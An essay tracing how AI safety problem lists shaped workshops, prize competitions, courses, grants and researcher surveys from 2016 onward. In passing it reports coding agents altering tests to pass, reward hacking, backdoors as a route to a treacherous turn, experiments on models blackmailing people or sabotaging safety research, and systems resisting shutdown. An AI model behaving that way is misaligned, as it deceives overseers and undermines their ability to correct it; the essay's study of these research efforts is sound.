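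These changes brought the workshop closer to the list by adding wrong objectives, which had been missing from the April call. The paper may have prompted the change, but Steinhardt had co-written it and already knew about the problem. A new organiser, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of Berkeley, was also working on how machines could learn objectives from people. Side effects, reward hacking and safe exploration still had no headings of their own.

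The sponsors of the December workshop included Open Philanthropy and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. CSER's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* counts 29 papers and explains that a centre devoted to existential risk sponsored a workshop on reliability because such events "embed safety in the wider field, and provide a publication venue". The Future of Life Institute's report on the conference listed two other events there under near-term safety and noted that this workshop also covered long-term problems.

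A further edition, *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, followed at ICML in 2017 and listed robustness, awareness and adaptation as its three aspects. It no longer had headings for monitoring, which had appeared in both 2016 calls, or value learning, which had appeared in one earlier call. Most of the remaining topics concerned distributional shift and adversarial attack, which already had academic communities, though adaptation still included adjusting to new objectives.

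### Familiar papers under new headings

By 2019 a workshop programme included the two least familiar problems on the 2016 list. Victoria Krakovna, who had led the work on relative reachability, helped organise a Safe ML workshop at ICLR that May, partly to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety. *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019) describes a programme in three areas. Specification, or defining what a system is for, included reward hacking and side effects. Robustness included safe exploration. Assurance, or monitoring and controlling a system in use, included interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. The programme also covered fairness and privacy, which Amodei and colleagues had left to other researchers.

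About 100 people attended the workshop, and the organisers accepted 35 papers. By Krakovna's count, only five concerned long-term safety. Of the other 30, 14 were about adversarial examples, meaning inputs designed to fool a model, five were about interpretability, and 11 covered safe reinforcement learning, other kinds of robustness, fairness, verification and privacy. Half of the near-term submissions were about adversarial examples, so the reviewers did not create this imbalance.

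This is the best available measurement of relabelling in a safety workshop. A researcher who had spent years attacking image classifiers could submit the next attack under "worst-case robustness" and have it published as safety work without changing the research. The headings covered twelve topics, but the papers were spread unevenly among them, and a listed topic such as side effects could still attract hardly any.

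The long-term papers were closer to what the 2016 list had asked for. Ryan Carey altered several standard test environments so that the reward an agent received differed from the true one, and tested a method called quantilization. A quantilizing agent chooses at random among the actions with high estimated rewards instead of always taking the highest, which makes it less likely to settle on an action that exploits a flaw in the reward it receives. The quantilizing agent earned more true reward in every environment than either an ordinary reinforcement learning agent or one that imitated demonstrations.

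Zachary Kenton and colleagues studied how the number of gridworlds agents trained in affected their ability to avoid catastrophes in new ones. Amodei and colleagues had proposed a nearly identical experiment in their discussion of safe exploration. Combining the judgements of several models helped, as did training a separate classifier to block dangerous actions.

David Krueger and colleagues described a failure the list had not included, in which an agent makes its task easier by changing the situations it faces. In their example, a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee could wake the owner early every morning, when the answer is more predictable. The fourth paper was a theoretical study of an agent that consults an adviser to avoid traps it could not escape. The fifth proposed private markets for AI regulation, which is not a machine learning problem.

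The speakers did try to steer the larger group of researchers toward new problems. Ian Goodfellow, one of the best-known researchers on adversarial examples, urged them to consider attackers who can do more than make tiny changes to an image, and a panel on priorities repeated the advice. Another panel suggested that a system gaming its reward has in effect found an adversarial example for the reward function, an argument Hendrycks later used to connect adversarial robustness with existential risk. The same panel also heard a warning that solutions to near-term problems might not be general enough for long-term ones, even where the problems look alike. But attendees could ignore all this advice and still have published a safety paper.

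The workshops at AAAI and IJCAI drew less on the lists. AAAI's first SafeAI workshop took place in Honolulu on 27 January 2019, and CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019) reports 22 papers. A team from IBM Research won the best-paper award for a way of detecting backdoors in neural networks, two years before Hendrycks and colleagues put the subject on their list. The call, *SafeAI 2019*, covered how to engineer trustworthy software architectures, how to make systems more ethically aligned, and what safety engineering could contribute. *AISafety 2022*, the call for a similar workshop at IJCAI in Vienna, proposed treating AI and safety engineering as a single discipline, with legal and ethical issues included.

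This is the language of engineers who certify aircraft and industrial machinery, and they had their own reasons to care about accidents. Their workshops lasted, and the fifth SafeAI, in February 2023, accepted 28 of 48 submissions, 17 as full papers and 11 as posters. The 2024 AISafety workshop was smaller and accepted eight of 11 submissions. The Amodei paper therefore can't be credited with every workshop that has "safety" in its title. Safety engineering also influenced the problem lists, since the 2021 list took its four areas from that field.

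### Prizes for discussing existential risk

The 2022 NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop followed a list more closely than its predecessors did. Its four topics were the four areas of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. The announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, referred readers to that paper for background and to the Pragmatic AI Safety post on how each problem relates to existential risk. The organisers believed the workshop was the first at a leading machine learning conference to discuss existential risk explicitly.

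The organisers offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for authors who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk from AI. The explanation had to engage with existing arguments for the risk or with strategies for reducing it. Authors put it in an appendix, similar to the "x-risk sheet" that Hendrycks and Mazeika had proposed earlier that year. The organisers were open about paying researchers to discuss existential risk.

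Entrants had to engage with the subject but did not have to agree with the arguments, though anyone who dismissed the risk entirely would have struggled to explain how an image classifier reduced it. The prize gave researchers a reason to read arguments they might otherwise never have seen, but also a reason to write whatever the judges seemed likely to reward. An appendix written for money is poor evidence of what its author believes, and even a sincere one may not affect the author's next project.

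In 2021 Hendrycks kept existential risk out of the list's main text for fear of losing academic readers. Only a year later, his nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, was offering those readers money to write about existential risk. The workshop seems to have been an attempt to reconnect the problems with the motive behind them after the problems had drawn people in.

The Center also ran competitions, which suited the list's more measurable problems. Hendrycks and colleagues had proposed contests on backdoors in neural networks, and the Trojan Detection Challenge at NeurIPS 2022 was a contest of this kind, with about $50,000 in prizes (a "Trojan" is a network with a backdoor). It is the most direct example of a proposal in one of the lists being carried out. The 2023 edition added a track on finding prompts that make language models misbehave, and drew over 125 teams and 3,400 submissions,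 according to *AISN #28*, the Center's year-end newsletter.

Those figures measure activity on a well-defined task. The same team can submit many times, and a competitor can do well without any interest in why people want to detect Trojans.

The Center also used prizes to encourage new benchmarks. *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas* offered $50,000 to $100,000 for each winning idea, and at least $100,000 in all, and gave four research categories to guide entrants. Its stated aim was to find benchmarks that would advance research on reducing existential risk. A later competition, SafeBench, offered $250,000 for benchmarks in robustness, monitoring, alignment and "safety applications". The first three categories keep the names of areas in the 2021 list, and the fourth is close to systemic safety. According to *AISN #45*, the Center's newsletter for the end of 2024, 120 researchers registered.

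By then the Center's workshops had started to move away from the list. Its NeurIPS workshop in December 2024 was organised around a kind of system, AI agents, rather than one of the list's four areas. It accepted 34 of 51 submissions.

### The Alignment Workshops

The safety nonprofit FAR.AI runs another series of events, the Alignment Workshops. The first took place a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The San Diego workshop in December 2025, just before NeurIPS, had over 300 registered attendees, according to *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* (Gleave, 2025). In those remarks, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI said it was the organisation's largest event so far and that many attendees were there for the first time.

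People attending this workshop for the first time may not be new to AI safety, since some could have worked on alignment for years without being invited or having a free week. Measuring how many people the workshop recruited to the field would require data on what first-time attendees worked on before and after it.

In his talk, Gleave sorted the risks into three categories instead of following either list: misuse by bad actors; misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend; and destabilization, in which millions of systems that each behave acceptably do harm together. The first category covers the deliberate misuse that the 2016 list had set aside. He still used the older vocabulary within these categories, discussing coding agents that altered tests to pass them and pointing the audience to a colleague's talk on using scalable oversight to reduce deception.

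In *AI in 2025*, the written version of his talk, Gleave (2025) argues that safeguarding only the most capable models is not enough, because bad actors gravitate to the most vulnerable system. In the talk itself, he added that unless there is widespread international regulation, researchers should make safety techniques so good that developers would be at a disadvantage without them, as happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Hendrycks had similarly hoped that a large research community would make safety cheap. But a method that every company wants for commercial reasons may be the kind that makes AI more capable, which Hendrycks and Mazeika had warned researchers about.

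In late 2022 organisers were paying researchers to mention existential risk. Three years later Gleave could open a workshop by discussing blackmail by AI models, assistance with biological weapons and sabotage of safety research, citing experiments on each. These experiments gave people something specific to study, as the lists had once done.

### From four headings to a syllabus

Workshops serve people who already have results, but students and researchers from other fields first need to learn the subject. A problem list doesn't teach it well, because it mentions hundreds of papers without explaining them. Hendrycks spent eight months of 2022 turning the 2021 list into a free online course, Introduction to ML Safety. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* says that researchers were unlikely to make much progress if simply given a reading list.

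The course has seven sections: a review of deep learning, an introduction to hazard analysis, robustness, monitoring, alignment, systemic safety and existential risk. Students work through lectures, readings and written assignments, and write code to implement methods for adversarial robustness, detect anomalies and search networks for Trojans. The announcement expressed the hope that universities would teach the course, which was more plausible for a course with assignments than for a collection of forum posts.

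The order of the course reflects the audience Hendrycks wanted to reach. Most existing courses relied on students being unusually open to the idea of existential risk from AI. According to the announcement, the field should not take that openness for granted if it was to bring in more machine learning researchers. The opening lecture mentions potential existential hazards, but the course argues the case at length after the technical material. In the final assignment, students evaluate the arguments for themselves.

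The course also explains the motivation that the 2021 paper had left to its companion pieces. Students learn in a single lecture that an attacker could plant a backdoor and that the main reason for studying backdoor detection is the hope of catching a treacherous turn. Power aversion, which is missing from the 2021 list, has its own lecture, but that lecture was not ready when the course opened because there was so little experimental work to teach.

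The first students to try it were in ML Safety Scholars, a summer programme that the Center ran online in 2022, mostly for undergraduates. *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* describes a nine-week schedule, with five weeks on machine learning and deep learning, then three on the areas of the list, and a final week on an optional project. Students who completed everything received $4,500, and those who skipped the project received $4,000.

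*ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*, by Thomas Woodside, who managed the programme, reports over 450 applications for just over 100 places. 63 students graduated and 41 dropped out. Personal, family or health problems were the most common reason for leaving, and many students had not believed the warning that the course would take 30 to 40 hours a week. The staff suspected 19 students of plagiarism, and at least two appeared to have enrolled intending to copy everything and collect the stipend.

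The stipend also helped students join, as most graduates said they could not have taken part without it. Only five gave it as their main reason for joining. Woodside thought some plagiarism was acceptable given the students the stipend allowed to take part, which is reasonable if the staff caught most of it. As with the existential risk prizes, paying people to take an interest will attract some who only want the money, and an organiser has to be able to tell them from the others.

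In a survey at the end of the programme, 44 of the 63 graduates said it had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said it had made them think it was less important. The survey left out the 41 participants who had dropped out. It was anonymous, but graduates had to complete it to receive their final payment. The summer's readings also contained too few counterarguments, by Woodside's own account.

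Most of these students already knew something about the subject. Among the graduates, 90 per cent had had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety, two-thirds had read a book on AI safety, and 29 per cent had completed an earlier course or reading group on it. This might be expected, since the Center had advertised mainly on effective altruism and AI safety forums and through student groups. Although the list had been written for machine learning researchers who did not care about existential risk, the first class to study it as a course consisted largely of young people who were already concerned about that risk but did not yet know much machine learning.

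For them, the list turned concern into technical training, a use it had not emphasised. The training went less well than planned because the deep learning section overran, leaving students about two weeks for safety instead of three, by Woodside's estimate. Instead of repeating the programme, the Center offered an eight-week version that autumn, with facilitators, for students who already knew deep learning.

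### Grants

Funders took an interest in the 2016 list immediately. On 22 June, Karnofsky recommended "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues, to Open Philanthropy's readers as a sign that the risks were tractable and as a guide to the research the organisation would be "most excited to fund". He disclosed that four of the paper's authors were advisers to Open Philanthropy, so the organisation was already inclined to like the list. Its sponsorship of Steinhardt's workshop later that year is consistent with that inclination.

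A year earlier, in July 2015, the Future of Life Institute had already awarded academics about $7 million, mostly from Elon Musk, for 37 projects. Its call for proposals drew on the priorities document by Russell and colleagues, which was enough to organise a grant programme even though it contained few ready-made experiments. A funder can describe what it wants in broad terms because applicants design the experiments. A concrete list is more useful to a doctoral student looking for a first project, who needs something more definite.

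Later calls used some of the lists' headings and dropped others. Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for alignment research on deep learning covered four areas: measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and honest AI. The work on human feedback grew out of scalable oversight, and honesty was one of the problems Hendrycks and colleagues listed that autumn. In 2025 the organisation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, announced another call with about $40 million for 21 research areas, which were in effect its own list of concrete problems.

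Governments also funded safety research. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation opened a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. It excluded projects that would improve safety mainly by making a system more accurate in general. This exclusion is close to the rule against capabilities externalities that Hendrycks and Mazeika had proposed the year before. It also shows one way to discourage relabelling, since a funder can ask whether a project would improve safety specifically, while a workshop reviewer asks whether a paper fits the topic. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project with about £15 million for outside researchers.

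Unlike a workshop paper, a grant can pay someone to work on a problem for several years. But the total amount awarded does not show how many recipients were new to safety. An established robustness laboratory and a newcomer from another field may receive equal sums, and only the newcomer's grant adds a person to AI safety.

### What the Center thought it was getting

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published estimates of what its programmes had achieved for their cost. It measured the benefit in "quality-adjusted research years". One of these is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a subject as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers ML Safety Scholars, and the Center modelled its conference events in the same way. For comparison, it also estimated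 the value of paying a very able scientist or doctoral student to work on Trojans.

| Programme | Cost | Estimated research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| One scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
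| One doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| ML Safety Scholars | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |

On these figures, a party was about 75 times as cost-effective as a major competition. In a simplified version of the model's calculation, an event costs $100,000 and reaches 100 researchers, each of whom then spends 1 per cent of a 60-year career on adversarial robustness instead of work unrelated to safety. The gain is 100 × 60 × 0.01 = 60 research years, or 600 per $1 million. It doubles if the true figure is 2 per cent, and is close to zero if the event has almost no lasting effect on their work.

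The Center also discounted research by 20 per cent for each year of delay, on the grounds that early work can shape a young field. At that rate, the 60 years of steady research in the example are worth about 4.5 years done now. Someone who expects the most useful safety work to depend on later, more advanced models would not apply this discount and would get far higher totals. The conference events would still rank in much the same order, because they are all meant to influence research straight away.

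The other weights reflect the Center's priorities. It valued a professor's time ten times as much as a scientist's, and an engineer's or a doctoral student's a tenth as much. This raised the estimates for the workshop and the social, which professors attended, and lowered the estimate for the Trojan challenge, where many of the competitors were engineers. The Center rated Trojan research as ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, and research on making AI averse to power as a hundred times as relevant. A hypothetical prize for power aversion was therefore estimated to produce 9,900 research years per $1 million, about 25 times the figure for the Trojan challenge.

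The Center assumed a tiny effect on each person. For the Trojan challenge, it assumed that half of the researchers who entered were already doing Trojan work with a relevance of 10, and that the other half were working on subjects with a relevance of 0.1, for an average of 5.05. It then assumed that the contest moved 2 per cent of their later research to Trojans, which raised the average to 0.98 × 5.05 + 0.02 × 10, or about 5.15. It assumed that the engineers did not change direction.

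So even the organisers expected nearly all of a typical competitor's research to continue as it would have without the contest. In their model, the typical paper was a one-off, written for a prize or a workshop and never followed up. The programmes looked worthwhile because reaching each person cost little: about $300 for the competition, $200 for the workshop and $15 for the social. Even a very small average change in what people work on can outweigh costs that low.

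Nobody had measured that change, so the Center asked people familiar with the programmes what participants had worked on and how the programme might have influenced them, then adjusted the answers for consistency. It acknowledged that this was "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter", and that two plausible views about relevance could produce results more than a thousand times apart. Attendance was also a rough guess, and for the social it included everyone who stayed more than five minutes. A reader who examined the published code calculated that the estimate for the social assumed the average attendee's research became about 25 per cent more relevant, and found this surprising for a single evening.

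The table is therefore not evidence that the workshop changed anybody's research. Some of the model's comparisons are still informative, because they depend less on the weights. In the model, cutting the workshop's prize money from $100,000 to $25,000 lowered the estimated benefit by less than a third, which suggests that the Center could have attracted most of the same people for much less.

The low figure for ML Safety Scholars reflects an assumption in the model that the programme made relatively little difference to the topics its students would later choose. This agrees with Woodside's finding that 90 per cent of graduates had earlier contact with the field.

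### What became of the participants

Woodside wrote that the real test would be the Center's next survey of the students, planned for the following spring. The main assumptions behind the 2023 estimates still relied on the judgement of staff and practitioners. Without follow-up data, an organiser can count papers, teams and graduates, but can't tell whether a student went on to run a safety laboratory or work in finance.

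More is known about what participants in some other programmes did afterwards. MATS pairs aspiring alignment researchers with experienced mentors. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, its survey of former participants, found that 49 per cent of those who replied were working or interning on alignment or on methods for controlling AI, and 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* used profiles of over 600 people from MATS and eight similar fellowships, and its preliminary figures show about 80 per cent still working in AI safety.

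These numbers are high, but the fellowships select people who already want to work in safety. About a fifth of the larger group had done at least one other fellowship, so more than one programme could count the same person as a success. The compiler was still looking for collaborators to help estimate what the fellows would have done without the fellowships.

The Center's own modellers described a better test that compares participants' research before and after a programme with that of similar people who did not take part. Most of the data needed to test a workshop this way are public, because researchers publish their work. For ML Safety Scholars, the roughly 350 rejected applicants were an obvious comparison group. They were presumably weaker on average than the admitted students, so the comparison would somewhat overstate the programme's effect. If they had nevertheless gone into safety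 at about the same rate as the admitted students, the course would have had little effect on whether people entered the field.

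## Whether the lists made safety respectable

Workshops and courses can recruit researchers only if working on safety doesn't harm their careers. Many people credit *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with removing that risk, and someone closely involved in publishing it has said that this was a large part of its purpose.

### How the authors gathered support

Amodei and Olah later helped found the AI company Anthropic, which published a recorded conversation among its founders called *Building Anthropic*. In it, Amodei recalls that he and Olah decided to write down some open problems in AI safety, partly to put off other work. Another founder describes the paper as "almost a kind of political project", explaining that many people did not take safety seriously at the time. He says the aim was to collect problems that researchers agreed were reasonable, many of which already had existing research,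 and to find credible authors at several institutions. He talked to about 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing the paper.

The second speaker was probably Olah. The transcripts give no names, but Amodei had just said that "Chris knows the story", and the speaker describes lobbying colleagues at Google Brain, where Amodei and Olah had adjacent desks. A transcript of the Anthropic conversation with automatic speaker labels also suggests it was Olah, though it seems to merge different people under one label.

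His account explains some features of the paper that otherwise look like weaknesses. Researchers had already written a lot about safe exploration and distributional shift, so including them did little to show that AI safety was a new field, but it gave sceptical readers something familiar to agree with. The four institutions on the title page also made it hard to dismiss the paper as one laboratory's opinion.

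The same speaker says the problems were "not really the right problems", but he still considers the paper important because it built a consensus that something real deserved attention. His criticism is more credible than his praise, since few people volunteer that their best-known paper chose the wrong problems. The criticism seems too harsh on reward hacking, though, which later became a common fault in coding agents.

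A founder who had come from physics thought the resistance arose because AI researchers had been scarred by the "AI winter", a long slump in funding and interest after earlier promises failed. They had learned that ambitious ideas were unwelcome, and nobody can worry about powerful AI without first believing that AI could become powerful. If he is right, the cleaning robot was useful because it let researchers discuss safety without having to say they held that belief.

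### The reception in 2016

Newspapers and websites covered the paper within days. eWeek's *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems* (2016) treated it as a serious response to concerns about future systems and linked it to a project by DeepMind and Oxford researchers, announced two weeks earlier, to develop a "kill switch" for rogue AI. Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Safety Rules Are Way More Boring Than Asimov’s* joked that the researchers had inexplicably chosen a cleaning robot over a sentient superintelligence bent on enslaving humanity, but being called boring suited authors who wanted to avoid alarm.

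Amodei was surprised by how well journalists had understood the paper. In the interview that Conn published that August, he contrasted headlines about Google getting practical about AI concerns with the usual stories about killer robots. Google had helped by presenting the paper on its research blog, where Olah wrote that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". This made the paper look better at the expense of earlier work, but it also gave reporters a way to distinguish the two.

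One of the reporters who covered the paper had tried to interview Amodei at a conference the year before. He later co-founded Anthropic, and he confirms in the founders' conversation that he wrote the story. Google also had a commercial interest in appearing responsible. MIRI's newsletter reported that in the same weeks Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company, publicly supported safety research and said doomsday scenarios were worth "thoughtful consideration".

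The most striking praise came from Oren Etzioni, who had publicly dismissed long-term worries about AI. Amodei told his interviewer that a news article had quoted Etzioni as saying, "These are the right people asking the right questions." The quotation is second-hand, and Amodei had an obvious interest in repeating it, but it is consistent with Etzioni's earlier objections. Amodei thought the paper appealed to such critics because it posed problems that researchers could write papers about.

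The paper won Etzioni's approval for research on accidents, but it did not change his mind about existential risk, a fear that lay behind some of that research. In a 2016 radio interview with the technology news site GeekWire, he had called the risk "way overblown" and less likely than an asteroid wiping out life on Earth. That autumn he published an article denying that experts saw superintelligence as a threat to humanity. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that many prominent experts did recognise the possibility, and Etzioni was still arguing with them in November.

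People who already had those fears also liked the paper. MIRI's newsletter called it "a very promising new AI safety research agenda", even though it competed with MIRI's own. Karnofsky was enthusiastic too, though four of the authors advised his organisation and he called them its friends. Their approval shows that the paper did not alienate the existing safety community, but it is little evidence of mainstream opinion.

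In October, the White House's report on AI discussed the paper's open problems, according to MIRI. Only a few months earlier, speakers at the White House's own workshops had insisted on keeping to short-term issues.

Amodei told his interviewer, Baum, that nobody had told him researchers should ignore these problems. Some colleagues cared more about fairness or AI's effects on the economy, but they did not object to others working on accidents. Baum suggested that indifference might be a bigger obstacle than opposition. When Baum had raised social questions as an engineer, his colleagues would listen politely and tell him to get back to work. Amodei had met this attitude too, and was content for much of the field to hold it as long as enough people worked on safety. He thought too few had done so a year earlier. Since joining OpenAI, he had heard from newcomers and established researchers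 who wanted to work on it.

These reactions are evidence that the paper was acceptable, but they make it look more influential than it was, because authors hear from people who liked their work and rarely from those who stopped reading after the abstract.

### What the surveys measured

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, and her colleagues surveyed machine learning authors in 2016, 2022 and 2023. They asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, "relative to how much it is currently prioritized", and offered five answers from "much less" to "much more". Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked a similar question in 2019.

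| Survey | Respondents | Wanted more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 47% or 49% |
| 2019 | 524 | 68%, using a different definition |
| 2022 | 738 | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 70% |

The first three surveys covered authors at leading machine learning conferences, and the 2023 survey included more venues. About 15 to 21 per cent of those invited responded each year. Many respondents received only some of the questions, so fewer people answered this one than the table suggests (1,329 in 2023, for example).

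The two figures for 2016 come from separate reports of the same survey. The table in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) shows that 35 per cent answered "more" and 12 per cent "much more", while AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives 35 and 14 per cent. The difference is small compared with the later rise.

Almost all of the rise between 2016 and 2022 was in the strongest answer, "much more", which went from 14 to 33 per cent. The share choosing "more" stayed at 35 per cent, and "about the same" fell from 38 to 20 per cent. If 300 people had answered in each year, chance would seldom move the total for "more" and "much more" by more than about 8 percentage points, and it moved by 20.

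Low response rates are a bigger concern, since people who care about safety may be more willing to complete a survey that asks about it. The surveys are therefore better evidence that support rose than of how high it was. If supporters were twice as likely to respond as other researchers, true support would have been about 32 per cent in 2016 rather than 49, and about 53 per cent in 2022 rather than 69, which is still a clear rise. For response bias alone to explain the rise, supporters' response rate relative to other researchers' would have had to more than double between the two surveys.

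AI Impacts also defined safety research broadly in its question, as work aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI beyond what improving its capabilities would achieve anyway. Its examples included research on long-term existential risk, work on making algorithms easier to interpret, formal verification, and policy research on spreading the benefits of AI. A respondent who dismissed existential risk but wanted more formal verification could therefore answer "much more".

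Zhang and colleagues defined safety differently in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at behaving as their operators intend, which is close to the language of the 2016 list. They warned that this definition might explain part of the difference from the earlier survey. A later experiment on the effect of wording is mildly reassuring, although it did not test the 2019 wording. The 2023 survey gave each respondent one of two versions of the question, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports no significant difference between the answers.

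The surveys also indicate that most researchers did not oppose safety work before the list could have had any effect. In 2016, only 11 to 13 per cent wanted it to have less priority. Karnofsky's conversations that year also gave him the impression that outright hostility was uncommon. If many researchers privately approved of safety research but thought their colleagues would look down on it, a paper signed by people at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley could have changed their behaviour without changing their opinions, which an anonymous survey would not detect.

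Support for safety research rose by 20 points between 2016 and 2022, but respondents' typical estimate of the risk of catastrophe did not change. In both years, they gave a median probability of 5 per cent to machines that outperform people at every task leading to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction. In 2022, 48 per cent of respondents put the probability at 10 per cent or more, and a quarter put it at zero.

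Researchers could also accept a problem as important without wanting to work on it. In a 2022 survey, AI Impacts showed respondents Stuart Russell's version of the argument that a very capable system with a slightly wrong objective would be dangerous. Of those asked, 58 per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But 40 per cent rated working on it immediately as less valuable than working on other problems in AI, while 27 per cent rated it as more valuable. More than half also thought it was harder than other problems. A list of experiments is meant to help people who hold these views.

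In 2022, AI Impacts tried to re-contact everyone who had completed its 2016 or 2019 survey. Comparing the same people's answers over time can distinguish researchers who changed their minds from younger ones who entered the field with different views. The overall percentages combine both effects, and a great many new people joined the field during those years.

AlexChalk (2025) asked on a forum for newer figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that results from a 2024 survey should be out soon. Other people have run more recent surveys with different questions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that 78 per cent of 111 AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle,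 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, a more drastic step than anything proposed in the 2016 or 2021 list.

### Counting safety papers

Writing a safety paper takes more commitment than answering a survey question, but a count of safety papers over time would depend heavily on how they were defined. A count for the 2019 ICLR workshop could include all 35 papers or only the five that Krakovna classed as long-term safety. Raw totals also rise as machine learning grows. If safety papers went from 200 to 400 while all machine learning papers went from 10,000 to 20,000, the share would still be 2 per cent.

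Relabelled papers are fairly good evidence that safety had become respectable, even though they are poor evidence of new research. Researchers who study adversarial examples could have chosen other workshops, and they probably would not have sent so many papers to one with "Safe" in its name if the word embarrassed them. By 2019, then, describing ordinary robustness research as safety work at least did not hurt a researcher's reputation. Zhang and colleagues found high support for safety research in the same year.

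### Which readings persuaded researchers

The lists were written on the assumption that machine learning researchers would respond better to technical problems than to philosophical arguments. Gates and Collin Burns, who both worked on AI safety, tested a version of this assumption in 2022. They chose authors at random from three leading machine learning conferences, showed them introductory readings on AI safety, and asked how much they liked and agreed with each one. The study had 28 participants, and most readings received between 28 and 30 ratings.

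The researchers preferred more technical, less philosophical readings written for a machine learning audience, usually by people in the field. Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI* did well. Essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, both of whom worked at Open Philanthropy, did badly. A commenter on *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, the write-up of the study, pointed out that these two essays might also have been the most direct about existential risk, and worried that gentler introductions could persuade more people but lead them to less relevant work.

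This is the closest thing to a direct test of the lists' style, and it supports the authors' judgement about their audience. But the study can't show which feature mattered. An essay that discusses extinction may also be longer, more philosophical and written by someone outside machine learning, and 28 people are too few to separate these effects. The commenter also suggested that few participants would have spent the hour or more needed to read Carlsmith's report. Researchers can also enjoy a technical paper on safety without changing what they work on.

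Some evidence suggests that discussing the risks openly does not put researchers off. Gates had earlier interviewed 97 AI researchers about risks from advanced AI, including the argument that a system would have reasons to resist being switched off. Five or six months later, 51 per cent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. But people can raise objections and get answers in a conversation, which they can't do with an essay or a problem list. Those who agreed to be interviewed may also have been unusually open to persuasion.

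Field's survey found that many experts did not know specific safety concepts, and that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with them. He concludes that people communicating about safety should begin by explaining the basic ideas. But concern could instead lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Either way, nine years after the 2016 list, more experts agreed that catastrophic risks deserved concern than could explain the ideas behind that concern.

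### Progress, ChatGPT and the 2023 statement

The obvious rival explanation is that safety became respectable because AI improved. Nicholas Carlini, who helped write the 2021 list, is a good example. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (Carlini, 2025), he writes that he was not worried about AI five years earlier but is now, and that his concern for society has risen with his excitement about what language models can do. He evidently helped write the list before he was worried, and he attributes his concern to the models.

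Many of the visible changes in the field fit this explanation. Gleave describes "an explosion of interest" in alignment since FAR.AI's first Alignment Workshop, held a few months after the release of ChatGPT. One of Anthropic's founders recalls that in 2014 there were "some things you couldn't say" in AI research, and thinks this timidity lasted until about 2022. That was six years after the Amodei paper, which makes it less likely that the paper made researchers comfortable with ambitious claims about AI.

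The surveys, however, do not show a jump after ChatGPT. AI Impacts stopped collecting responses for its 2022 survey on 3 August, almost four months before ChatGPT came out. It ran the next survey in October 2023, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). By then, millions of people had used the chatbot and several open letters about AI risk had made headlines. Support for giving safety more priority went from 69 to 70 per cent. If the 2019 figure is comparable, nearly all of the rise had happened before GPT-3.

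Changes in researchers' forecasts don't match the rise in support for safety research either. Support rose sharply between 2016 and 2022, but forecasts hardly moved. In 2016, researchers gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. In 2022, they gave the same odds for 2059. Between 2022 and 2023, a related forecast, for when every human occupation could be fully automated, moved from 2164 to 2116, but support hardly changed.

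The wording of the question may have hidden some of ChatGPT's effect. Researchers were asked whether safety should have more priority than it currently does, so their answers depend on how much it already has. A researcher who became more worried during 2023, but also saw companies and governments begin to spend more on safety, could have given the same answer as before. Steady support for "more" while the existing effort grows implies that researchers want a larger total effort.

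Progress could also have raised support for safety research without making anyone expect superintelligence sooner. Companies deployed image classifiers, recommendation systems and driver-assistance software widely between 2016 and 2019, and public failures of such systems give people a reason to want more safety research. Amodei's interest had begun this way. The 2016 paper gave researchers a vocabulary for these failures, but many researchers would have encountered them without it.

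The best-known public endorsement of concern about AI is a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, released in May 2023. It began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) recounts that hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Hinton and Bengio had shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, so it became hard to describe the concern as one held only by outsiders.

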